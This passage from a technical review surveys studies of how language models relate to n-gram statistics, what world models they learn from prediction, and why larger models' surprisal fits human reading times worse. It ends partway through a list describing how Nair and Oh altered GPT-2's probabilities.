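In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what models rely on when they learn something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

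F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer's force predictions followed no such law. The formulas that best fitted them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello and fine-tuned them to output complete boards. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the correct ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on whatever information about the board is enough to find legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier probing results, since a network can encode the whole board without relying on all of it when learning a new task from a few examples.

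Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure with orbits to how coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The transformer started training with no information about which intervals were neighbours, and it never fully learned how they were arranged. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute the distance r in Newton's law.

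Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. With a long context, the transformers fitted an ellipse to the whole path, much as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. When limited to the most recent positions, they represented the forces instead. If the time step is short, two successive positions are enough to compute the next one from Newton's law, while fitting an ellipse takes more of the path.

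The failure therefore doesn't show that a transformer can't learn Newton's law through prediction. But an ellipse predicts an orbit as well as Newton's law does, so accurate predictions alone don't show which description a model has learned. Liu and colleagues also had to change the training task from choosing tokens to predicting numbers, and they knew which law they were looking for.

### Seating puzzles

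Networks trained only on routes or orbits may behave differently from models pre-trained on natural text, so Vafa and colleagues (2024) also gave eight language models puzzles in English about three people in three seats, with statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". When the statements determined who sat in each seat, GPT-4 always answered correctly and Llama-3 70B did so 98% of the time.

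The models were much less consistent when they had to judge which further statements were still possible. If two sets of statements allow exactly the same seating arrangements, a model should accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this compression test, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that a language model can reliably solve a puzzle without consistently tracking which possibilities remain.

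## How much frequency, n-grams and word similarity explain of model predictions

Tests of grammar and of described situations mostly use sentences in which simple cues fail, but these cues often work in ordinary text. Michaelov and colleagues measured how closely language models' predictions on ordinary English follow three of them: how frequent a word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar it is to its context.

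### Predicting a model's predictions

Michaelov and colleagues analysed 1,418 checkpoints. Most belong to Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a mixed collection of texts called the Pile. The rest come from GPT-2 models trained on web pages and from 18 small models that the researchers trained themselves. Twelve of the small models use Mamba or RWKV, architectures that carry a memory forward through the text instead of using attention.

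The test sentences came from the web, and neither training corpus contained them. From each sentence, the researchers picked one word at random, no earlier than the fifth, and recorded the probability that each checkpoint gave it after the preceding words. They fitted their regressions to about 78,000 such words and checked them on 39,000 others. For every word, they also calculated three predictors:

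- Frequency: the word's unigram probability in the training text.
- 5-gram probability: its probability after the preceding four words, with stupid backoff to shorter sequences.
- Similarity: the cosine of the angle between the word's fastText vector and the average vector of the words before it. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way.

The regression for each checkpoint was

log p(word | context) = b₀ + b₁ × log p₁ + b₂ × log p₅ + b₃ × similarity + error

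where p₁ is the unigram probability and p₅ the 5-gram probability. The researchers gave all the variables the same spread, so the sizes of b₁, b₂ and b₃ are comparable. The predictors overlap, since a common word tends to have a high 5-gram probability as well. The weight b₁ therefore measures how much frequency matters among words with the same 5-gram probability and similarity. The share of the variation that the three predictors explain together is

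R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of log p(word | context))

### Three phases of training

Every model went through the same three phases. In the first, the weight of frequency rose steeply from about zero and the weight of similarity also grew, while the weight of the 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the weight of frequency fell and the weight of the 5-gram probability rose. In the third, the weights began to level off.

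The models' predictions had the strongest simple correlation with unigram probability at first, then with bigram probability, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the larger models.

The order makes sense because a model can learn that "the" is common from any stretch of text but needs far more text to see a particular five-word sequence several times. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system trained on next-token prediction may have to pass through these phases. From training step 80 onwards, the predictions of their own 18 models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. But the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for larger models comes from transformers alone. Larger Pythia models generally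 entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one.

### What the explained share means

The three predictors explain the most variation in the models' predictions during a brief stage early in training, when frequency has its greatest weight. At that stage, R² peaks at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, and the study's headline figure of 98% is the highest of these peaks. A model this early in training has learned little beyond which words are common. R² then drops sharply. It levels off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and falls furthest in the largest, but stays above 0.5 even in those.

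During this last phase, the largest Pythia models were already pulling ahead of the smaller ones on benchmarks, including BLiMP. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models' predictions reflect more complex cues at this stage. The timing is consistent with that inference, but the unexplained part of the predictions need not consist of grammar and meaning. It also includes anything the models learn from sequences of more than five words, and kinds of similarity that fixed word vectors don't capture.

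With an R² of 0.5, such cues could still have a large effect on the model's predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-probabilities of the test words have a standard deviation of 5 bits. With an R² of 0.98, the typical error is 5 × √0.02 ≈ 0.7 bits, so the regression's estimate of a word's probability is off by a factor of about 1.6. With an R² of 0.5, it is 3.5 bits, or a factor of about 12, which is more than enough to change whether "is" or "are" is more probable.

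Rare but informative cases hardly affect R², just as they hardly affect the training loss. If knowledge of agreement makes one test word in 1,000 eight times as probable as the regression predicts (a difference of 3 bits), this adds 0.001 × 3² = 0.009 to a total variance of 25 and lowers R² by less than 0.0004. A model that has learned agreement could therefore have almost the same R² as one that hasn't.

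A high R² also doesn't show that a model computes its predictions from frequencies and n-grams. N-gram probabilities estimate how likely a word really is, so any good predictor will largely agree with them, however it works. A model that knew English grammar would predict a verb after "to", and so would a bigram table. Michaelov and colleagues found that R² barely changed when they took the n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on. This suggests that the predictors capture general facts about English more than the specifics of a particular model's training data.

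The regression also covers only the word that the writer used. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.1 contributes the same data point whether it gives "is" 0.001 or 0.5. A test with minimal pairs would distinguish these two cases. The test data probably favour the simple predictors too, because every test word is a single token in all the models' vocabularies, the sentences contain no names, and no earlier sentences provide context.

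The weights show that even late in training, the models gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram probabilities would justify. This bias was stronger in small models and resembles the preference for common verb forms that Wei and colleagues found in BERT. It may affect how well a model's surprisal predicts human reading times.

### Choosing the best n-gram rule for each prediction

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares models' whole probability distributions with n-gram statistics, using a much larger set of rules. Each rule keeps some of the preceding tokens, drops others and may replace some with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule uses what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Another drops "tired" and uses what followed "the dog". A third uses what followed "the", any one token and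 "dog". Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules for up to seven tokens of context.

For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first. Nguyen tested two models, one with 160 million parameters trained on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the top tokens matched on new text.

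| Rules, with up to seven tokens of context | Stories (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff: always use the longest sequence found in the training text | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Best ordinary n-gram for each prediction | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Best rule for each prediction, if rules can also drop tokens | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Best rule for each prediction, if rules can also use wildcards | 78.9 | 67.7 |

Only backoff predicts without knowing the model's output. The best ordinary n-gram uses the same tables of counts, but choosing it after seeing the model's output raises the match by about 9 points. The other rules add about 14 more points for the stories and 15 for Wikipedia, and some of this gain must also come from having more rules to choose from. In the extreme case, a set with one rule for each token in the vocabulary, each always predicting that token, would match the model every time.

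Nguyen raises this problem and replies that the closest rule's whole distribution also gets nearer to the model's as the set of rules grows. But adding rules can never make the closest one worse, so some improvement was guaranteed. The remaining distance is more informative. Even with all the rules available, an average of 27% of the closest rule's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the model's distribution for the stories, and 39% for Wikipedia.

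Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because there is not yet a way to tell from the context alone which rule will fit. The backoff scores, 57% and 44%, better indicate how well n-grams alone can predict a model's first choice, although a more sophisticated n-gram model might score higher.

Some of Nguyen's other findings depend less on this choice. As the model trained on the stories, its distributions first moved closer to the rules with up to four tokens of context and then away from them, but kept moving closer to the rules with six or seven. This matches the phases Michaelov and colleagues found, but for whole distributions instead of single words. Nguyen also trained the same model five times with the text in different orders. Where the five versions agreed, an n-gram rule usually described their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training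 text.

The link between a model's output and its training text also depends on the task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired phrases from questions with related phrases from their answers and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document of the Pile. They correlated these counts with the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answer phrases. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for exam questions on many subjects and not significant for translation. It grew with model size only for trivia. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at translation and reasoning mainly by generalising. But the Pythia models solved less than 5% of the study's maths problems, so the results offer little evidence about models that reason well.

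### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside trained models for the parameters that produce the simplest n-gram predictions, those based on the current token alone. They studied Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. For each model, they searched for a small set of parameters that would make bigram predictions by itself, with nearly all the others set to zero. They left the trained values unchanged and learned a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each parameter, by minimising

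loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model) + λ × (average mask value)

The cross-entropy is the average surprisal the masked model would have if the next tokens followed the bigram probabilities. The second term penalises keeping parameters, so a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The search gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, so that the mask either removes a parameter or keeps it whole. The mask did not apply to the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

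In every model, the best subnetwork's surprisals had a correlation of more than 0.95 with those of a bigram model. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the maskable parameters were enough for a correlation of 0.96, whereas the full model's correlation was 0.63. The best match needed about 10 million parameters regardless of the model's size, which is a smaller share of the parameters in larger models.

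Chang and Bergen then set only the subnetwork's parameters to zero. The loss rose drastically, and the model repeated a single common token over and over. Removing the same number of random parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The researchers had also selected a second subnetwork to reproduce the full model's predictions as well as possible. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the two subnetworks shared 15 times as many parameters as expected by chance.

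The subnetwork persisted long after the full model's predictions had diverged from bigram predictions. In that Pythia model, it was most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. Half a million parameters gave a correlation of about 0.95 at step 4,000 and still gave 0.92 at the end of training, at step 143,000.

This is much better evidence than a regression provides that models contain something like a bigram table, but it doesn't mean that their predictions are mostly bigram predictions. The largest share of the subnetwork's parameters is in the first layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. In the full model, the first layer turns a representation of the current token into one closer to a prediction of the next. If the later layers refine that first guess, removing it would give them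 inputs unlike any they received in training. This could severely damage the final predictions even if they depended mainly on the refinements.

The search can also create some of what it finds, since it found bigram subnetworks even in networks with random parameters. Their correlations with bigram surprisals were lower than after training but could still be high, particularly when the random network used a trained model's parameters for turning tokens into vectors and back. As with probes, researchers therefore have to compare the trained model with a random one. The higher correlations after training and the effects of removing the subnetworks suggest that those in trained models are not just products of the search.

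Models also seem to store some longer sequences. In 2024, Elena Voita and colleagues found neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond only to a few particular n-grams, and larger models had more of these neurons.

### Counting n-grams in the prompt

A model can also use n-grams from its input. If a first name has appeared three times in an article, always followed by the same surname, the model can predict the surname even if the name never appeared in training.

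*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this ability with artificial languages. Each language is defined by a random network of 4 to 12 states, in which every move from one state to another produces a symbol. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language, and a transformer predicts each next symbol. The test languages were not in the training data, so the transformer has to learn their patterns from the prompt.

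In a transformer with eight layers and one attention head in each, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they brought information about the two preceding tokens into each hidden state. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. If the prompt ended in "n h", this head attended to every token that had followed an earlier "n h". Averaging over those tokens gives a trigram estimate based on the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues call these n-gram heads. In models trained on natural text, other researchers had already found a simpler version that matches only one token, called the induction head.

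The transformer's output fitted this account. Distances between predictions were measured on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a trigram model based on the prompt, 0.31 from those of an algorithm designed to reconstruct the network of states, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that received only the unigram, bigram and trigram frequencies in the prompt and learned how to combine them.

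Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads, which matched the last one, two or three tokens, into a transformer with 340 million parameters and trained it on 7 billion tokens of natural text. Its perplexity was 15.82, compared with 16.96 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Counting n-grams in the prompt therefore helps with ordinary text too, and a transformer of this size doesn't fully learn to do it by itself. They didn't remove the learned n-gram heads to test whether the transformer needed them.

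### What transformers can represent and learn

A transformer needs two layers to form the usual kind of *induction head*. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough to count n-grams of any length in the prompt.

Exact counting has the same weakness as a raw n-gram model, since most long sequences in a prompt have never occurred earlier in it. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that attention can solve this problem without a separate backoff rule. In the simplest version of their two-layer construction, each earlier position s counts as evidence for the token found there, with a weight that depends on how well the tokens before it match the end of the prompt:

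weight of position s = e^(β × number of matching tokens)

The predicted probability of a token is its share of the total weight. Suppose the prompt ends in "A B" and the model compares the last two tokens. Earlier in the prompt, C followed "A B" once and E followed "D B" three times. If e^β is 10, C gets a weight of 10² = 100 and E gets 3 × 10 = 30. Ignoring positions with no match, which each have a weight of 1, C has a probability of 100/130 = 0.77 and E has 0.23. If "A B" had never occurred before, E would have almost all the weight, so the model would automatically back off to the one-token match. A very large β makes the model count exact matches only.

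D'Angelo and colleagues also show that a special token at the start of the text can add a small fixed count for every word in the vocabulary, which prevents probabilities of zero. They trained small transformers on sequences drawn from a vocabulary of five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned attention patterns much like those in the construction. When sequences with the same last symbol had similar continuations, these transformers predicted better than counting with any fixed added count. The results come from tiny artificial vocabularies, but they show how an attention head could produce the blend of short and long n-grams that Akyürek and colleagues observed.

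*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a possible reason why training proceeds in stages. When a transformer learns to count n-grams in the prompt, solutions based on shorter n-grams are near-stationary points, where the training loss is almost flat. Gradients there are small, so training can slow down before the model learns to use longer n-grams. Whether this also explains the phases in models trained on natural text is an open question, because those phases involve n-grams from the training text rather than the prompt.

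*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. The transformer can use n − 1 attention heads, each of which retrieves one of the preceding n − 1 tokens, or n − 1 layers that retrieve them in turn. The proof requires a form of attention that can ignore a token completely, whereas standard attention gives every available token some weight. A full n-gram table would also be impractically large, since a 5-gram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible contexts.

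In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings generated from random n-gram models. They measured D(p ‖ q), the extra surprisal from using the learned probabilities instead of the true ones. In some of the n-gram models, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, so what followed one context gave no information about what followed another. On these models, with 6-grams and 16 symbols, the extra surprisal per string was 50 for the best counting method and 86 for the transformer.

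In other n-gram models, the probabilities came from vectors that contexts shared, so similar contexts had similar continuations. On these models, the transformer did better than counting on all but the smallest problems. With 12-grams and 256 symbols, its extra surprisal was 34, compared with 90 for counting. A neural n-gram model like the one Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2003 did better still, with 11.

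Natural language is much more like the second kind, since the words that follow "the cat" help predict the words that follow "the dog". A transformer whose predictions match n-gram probabilities has therefore probably learned many of those probabilities through such similarities, without storing each sequence separately. This would also help explain how BERT could choose the right verb form for subject–verb pairs that never appeared together in its training data.

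## Reading times and the size of the model

People read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones, so researchers expected that the better a language model predicts text, the better its probabilities would account for reading times. Most studies of English found this until about 2020. Since then, larger and more accurate transformers have fitted reading times worse than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why.

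### Surprisal theory

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 proposed that the effort of processing a word w in a context c is proportional to its surprisal:

effort = constant × −log p(w | c)

Under surprisal theory, every halving of a word's probability adds the same amount of reading effort, whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. Grammar, meaning and background knowledge affect that effort only by changing the probability.

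Nobody can directly observe this probability, because it is the reader's own. Researchers use a language model's probability in its place, as *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains. A poor fit to reading times could therefore mean that the theory is wrong or just that the model predicts differently from people.

Researchers measure reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the reading time is the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records where the reader looks. A word's first-pass duration runs from when the eyes first land on it until they first leave it. Its go-past duration runs until they first move on to a later word, including any time spent looking back at earlier words.

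To measure how well a model fits, researchers run two regressions on the same reading times. The baseline regression uses simple properties such as a word's length and position, and the full one adds the model's surprisal:

gain = log-likelihood(baseline + surprisal) − log-likelihood(baseline)

A regression has a higher log-likelihood when it makes the observed reading times more probable, so a larger gain from adding surprisal means that surprisal improves the predictions more. Gains also depend on the baseline and the amount of data, so they are only comparable within a study.

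### From better to worse

*Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) compares seven models trained on about 0.8 billion words of news. It uses almost 290,000 first-pass durations from the Dundee corpus, recorded while ten people read newspaper editorials. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Perplexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|
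| Bigram | 291 | 151 |
| Trigram | 191 | 218 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| LSTM mixed with 5-gram | 73 | 284 |

Across the seven models, perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in the gain. Surprisal itself had only a small effect. When a word's probability was ten times lower, people spent about 3 milliseconds longer on it and about 4 milliseconds longer on the next word.

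The LSTM fits this pattern less well. It predicted the text much better than the 5-gram model but fitted reading times only slightly better, and mixing in the 5-gram probabilities raised the gain by 53. The mixture also predicted the text better, so the comparison can't show whether people read like n-gram models or like better models in general.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 transformers with 124 million to 66 billion parameters on reading times from the Dundee corpus and the Natural Stories corpus. For Natural Stories, 181 people read ten English stories at their own pace. In all three model families and on both corpora, surprisal improved the fit to reading times less with each step up in model size.

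Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, looked for the point where the trend reverses by testing checkpoints of eight Pythia models, which all saw the same text in the same order. Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. After 300 billion tokens, each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one. The nearest saved checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could lie anywhere between about one and four billion tokens.

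They also trained smaller models from scratch, and the smallest fitted reading times less well than slightly larger ones. Across all sizes, the fit followed a single curve, improving and then worsening as perplexity fell. The 2018 and 2022 studies are compatible because Goodkind and Bicknell's models were still on the rising part of this curve.

Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, found the same decline in Mamba and RWKV models, so it isn't specific to transformers. In four of six sets of reading data, larger models fitted significantly worse. The clearest exception was a set of sentences that researchers had written to vary how predictable one word was. More accurate models fitted that set better.

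### Knowing and remembering too much

Oh and Schuler found that the worse fit came mainly from names, other nouns and adjectives. For these words, the largest models' average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', so the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. For example, a large model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but people take longer to process a name like "Elvis Presley" than a phrase like "a singer".

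These errors also affect other words. Because large models' surprisals are lower overall, the regression adds more reading time for each bit of surprisal. It then predicts reading times that are too long for words such as conjunctions, whose surprisal hardly changes with model size.

Oh and Linzen argue that large models fit reading times badly because they have more knowledge and better memory than readers do. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training data contained as many as 15 trillion. Models can also memorise a passage after a few exposures. A large model can therefore predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where he was born.

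Transformers also keep earlier words available without decay. If a minor character reappears after thousands of words, a model can retrieve the name from its context. In studies with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People guessed these words less accurately, and their reading sped up less than it would have if they had remembered the passage verbatim.

One finding links the effect to what particular readers know. Training a model on some biology and physics textbooks improved its fit to readers with expertise in those subjects, but too much of this training made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, which don't vary memory in a controlled way. They propose asking people whether they know particular facts and measuring how long they take to read sentences about those facts.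 This would be a much better test than comparing models of different sizes, which differ in more than their factual knowledge.

### Reading and short n-grams

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose instead, in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, that reading times for ordinary text mainly reflect short n-grams, and that a model therefore fits them best when its predictions are most like an n-gram model's.

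Part of Michaelov and Levy's argument concerns timing. The first pass over a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start preparing the next eye movement at least 110 milliseconds in advance. They calculate that it starts preparing to leave a word at most 450 milliseconds after the eyes landed on the previous word. Brain recordings suggest that people are still activating the previous word's meaning at that point, so they have hardly had time to combine it with the rest of the sentence. But they may already have recognised the word, which is enough for a bigram prediction.

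In their first experiment, Michaelov and Levy calculated surprisals from n-gram counts in six corpora (OpenWebText, C4, the Pile, Dolma, DCLM and OLMo-Mix), which range from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They compared these surprisals with reading times from the Provo corpus, for which 84 people read 55 short English passages. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation fell with each longer n-gram. Larger corpora tended to lower the correlations for trigrams and longer sequences, but if anything raised them slightly for unigrams and bigrams. These correlations don't adjust for word length. Common words tend to be short, so length may explain some of the advantage of unigrams.

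The second experiment followed the Pythia models through training. For each checkpoint, Michaelov and Levy calculated two correlations across the words of the Provo corpus:

A = correlation of the model's surprisal with n-gram surprisal

B = correlation of the model's surprisal with reading time

A and B rose and fell together across the models' training phases. The third experiment added two more model families, Open GPT-2 and Gemstone, and the GECO corpus, for which 14 people read a novel. The table shows the correlation between A and B for first-pass durations.

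| Models | Provo: unigram | Provo: bigram | Provo: trigram | GECO: unigram | GECO: bigram | GECO: trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

### What a correlation between correlations can show

A correlation of 0.99 between a checkpoint's resemblance to a bigram model and its fit to reading times means that the resemblance almost exactly predicts how well the checkpoint fits relative to other checkpoints. The fit could still be poor at every checkpoint, so the correlation doesn't mean that bigrams explain 99% of the variation in reading times.

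Nor does it show that everything else in the model's predictions is irrelevant to reading. The definition of partial correlation gives

B = A × r + p × √((1 − A²)(1 − r²))

where r is the correlation between n-gram surprisal and reading time, and p is the correlation that remains between the model's surprisal and reading time after accounting for n-gram surprisal. If p is always zero, B is proportional to A and the correlation between them is exactly 1. But suppose that r is 0.4 and p is 0.1, so the model's other information does help. If A takes the values 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 at three checkpoints, B is 0.31, 0.36 and 0.40, and the correlation between A and B is still above 0.99.

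Other properties that rise and fall on the same schedule would also correlate with B. Neighbouring checkpoints of one model are similar, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Comparing the different kinds of n-gram is more informative. For Pythia on GECO, B followed the resemblance to bigrams much more closely than the resemblance to unigrams, so a preference for common words doesn't fully explain the result. For Gemstone, however, B followed the resemblance to all three kinds of n-gram about equally closely.

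A more direct test would put n-gram surprisal and each checkpoint's surprisal into the same regression. Michaelov and Levy note that the best neural checkpoints correlate slightly better with reading times than the n-grams do. The neural models may estimate rare n-grams better, or capture something else that affects reading, such as whether a word is related in meaning to its neighbours.

### Why frequency adds to surprisal

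A word's frequency often helps to predict its reading time even when the regression already includes a language model's surprisal. This may seem odd because the model's probability already reflects frequency:

−log p(w | c) = −log p(w) − log [p(w | c) / p(w)]

The first term on the right is the word's unigram surprisal. The second subtracts the help that the context gives. Suppose that readers get only a fraction k of this help. Their surprisal is then

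reader's surprisal = k × (−log p(w | c)) + (1 − k) × (−log p(w))

A regression can therefore fit reading times better by including both terms. Suppose "Presley" has an overall probability of one in a million, which is a surprisal of about 20 bits, and a model gives it a probability of 1/2 after "Elvis", which is 1 bit. If k is 0.5, the reader's surprisal is about 10.5 bits.

As models learn to use the context better than readers do, k falls and frequency becomes more useful for predicting reading times. This agrees with a result that Michaelov and Levy cite, in which adding unigram and bigram surprisal improved the regression more for better models. But k could be below 1 because readers lack knowledge, forget the context or rely on short n-grams, and the result doesn't favour any of these explanations. Common words might also be easier to recognise regardless of context.

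Word frequency alone doesn't explain why larger models fit reading times worse. Oh and Schuler report that in an earlier study of GPT-2, larger models still had a worse fit when the baseline included unigram surprisal.

### Predictions from inner layers

All these comparisons use the probabilities from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, also calculated surprisal at earlier layers. With a method called the logit lens, they took a hidden state from an inner layer and applied the step that normally turns the last hidden state into probabilities. They also used the tuned lens, which first adjusts the hidden state with a learned linear transformation.

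They tested 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters on 15 datasets. The table shows average gains with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000, for five equal parts of the network. In the Maze task (last row), the reader sees two words at each step and has to choose the one that continues the sentence.

| Data | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
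| First-pass duration, Dundee | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. This comparison favours models with more layers to choose from, but in models with a billion or more parameters, typically about 80% of the inner layers fitted reading times better than the last layer of any model in the same family. The share varied, and was zero for the billion-parameter Pythia model on the Dundee corpus.

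Eye-tracking data in 13 languages gave less consistent results. For multilingual models, an earlier layer fitted the data better than the last layer in 55 of 66 cases, but larger models still fitted worse in several languages.

Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more human-like ones. But they also found that the deeper a layer was, the less its surprisal resembled bigram surprisal (a correlation of −0.92). The layers that fit ordinary reading best are therefore also among the most bigram-like. Chang and Bergen likewise found that the first layer contains much of a model's bigram subnetwork. So Kuribayashi and colleagues' result supports Michaelov and Levy's explanation more than it offers an alternative. The regressions accounted for the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, so the better fit of these layers can't come from word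 frequency alone.

Using inner layers reduced the errors most for long and rare words. This also fits the idea that large models' final predictions are too good on words that readers can't anticipate.

### Where the explanations differ

Michaelov and Levy's explanation, which relies on short n-grams, can't easily explain the Maze results. In the Maze task, readers have to use the context to choose the right word, and the bigram-like early layers fit their response times poorly. Yet smaller models fit the Maze times for Natural Stories better than larger ones, even when Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer. Oh and Linzen's account can explain this, because people may use the context fully and still have learned less than a large model.

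Sentences written for experiments provide another test. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes the set on which more accurate models fitted reading times better. It includes "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses in class" and a sentence that begins "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses". The four words before "glasses" are the same in both, so a 5-gram model gives it the same probability. But people read such words faster when the earlier context makes them predictable. Michaelov and Levy accept that n-grams are not a complete account and limit their claim to ordinary text, where they expect distant context to have less measurable effect. The glasses example requires no unusual factual knowledge, so Oh and Linzen's account doesn't predict that larger models should do worse on it.

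Studies that limit a model's access to earlier words don't distinguish between the explanations, because a weaker memory for context makes a model more like both a forgetful reader and an n-gram model. Several found a better fit to reading times when they gave the model only a few recent words or increased its attention to them, although Oh and Linzen also cite a study with less favourable results.

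The results for recurrent models are some evidence against perfect short-term memory as the main reason larger models fit reading times worse. Mamba and RWKV compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, and RWKV also gives less weight to older tokens. Even so, larger versions of both fitted ordinary reading worse than smaller ones, and Michaelov and colleagues found that neither type fitted eye-tracking data better than Pythia at any size. However, these models may still remember far more than people do.

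The two accounts are compatible. Short n-grams explain why bigram-like checkpoints and layers fit ordinary reading so well, while excessive knowledge better explains the errors on names and the decline on the Maze task.

### Completing sentences

Researchers can also measure people's predictions by asking them to supply the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares such answers with the predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It uses 3,085 English sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee".

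Larger models generally ranked people's answers more accurately. The correlation between the models' predictions and 5-gram scores also fell, from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 for the largest. People's answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with 5-gram scores and 0.01 with word frequency. Even the best model gave people's answers too little probability, with an average of only about 0.25 for words that three-quarters of people supplied.

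Larger models therefore match people's answers better but fit their reading times worse. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that completing a sentence depends more on meaning and distant context, while reading depends more on local word statistics. People also have unlimited time to think of an answer. Another possible reason is that the comparison covers only words that people supplied, so it leaves out the unexpected names and facts where large models differ most from readers.

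Human completions are themselves poor predictors of reading times, which might suggest that reading involves a different kind of prediction. Nair and Oh found that surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model predicted reading times better than surprisal from completions on four of six measures. They then changed GPT-2's probabilities in three ways:

- They estimated the probabilities from a sample of GPT-2's guesses, with as many guesses as there were human answers (about 40 to 90 for each context).
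- They grouped words with similar meanings and gave each word the probability of its whole group.
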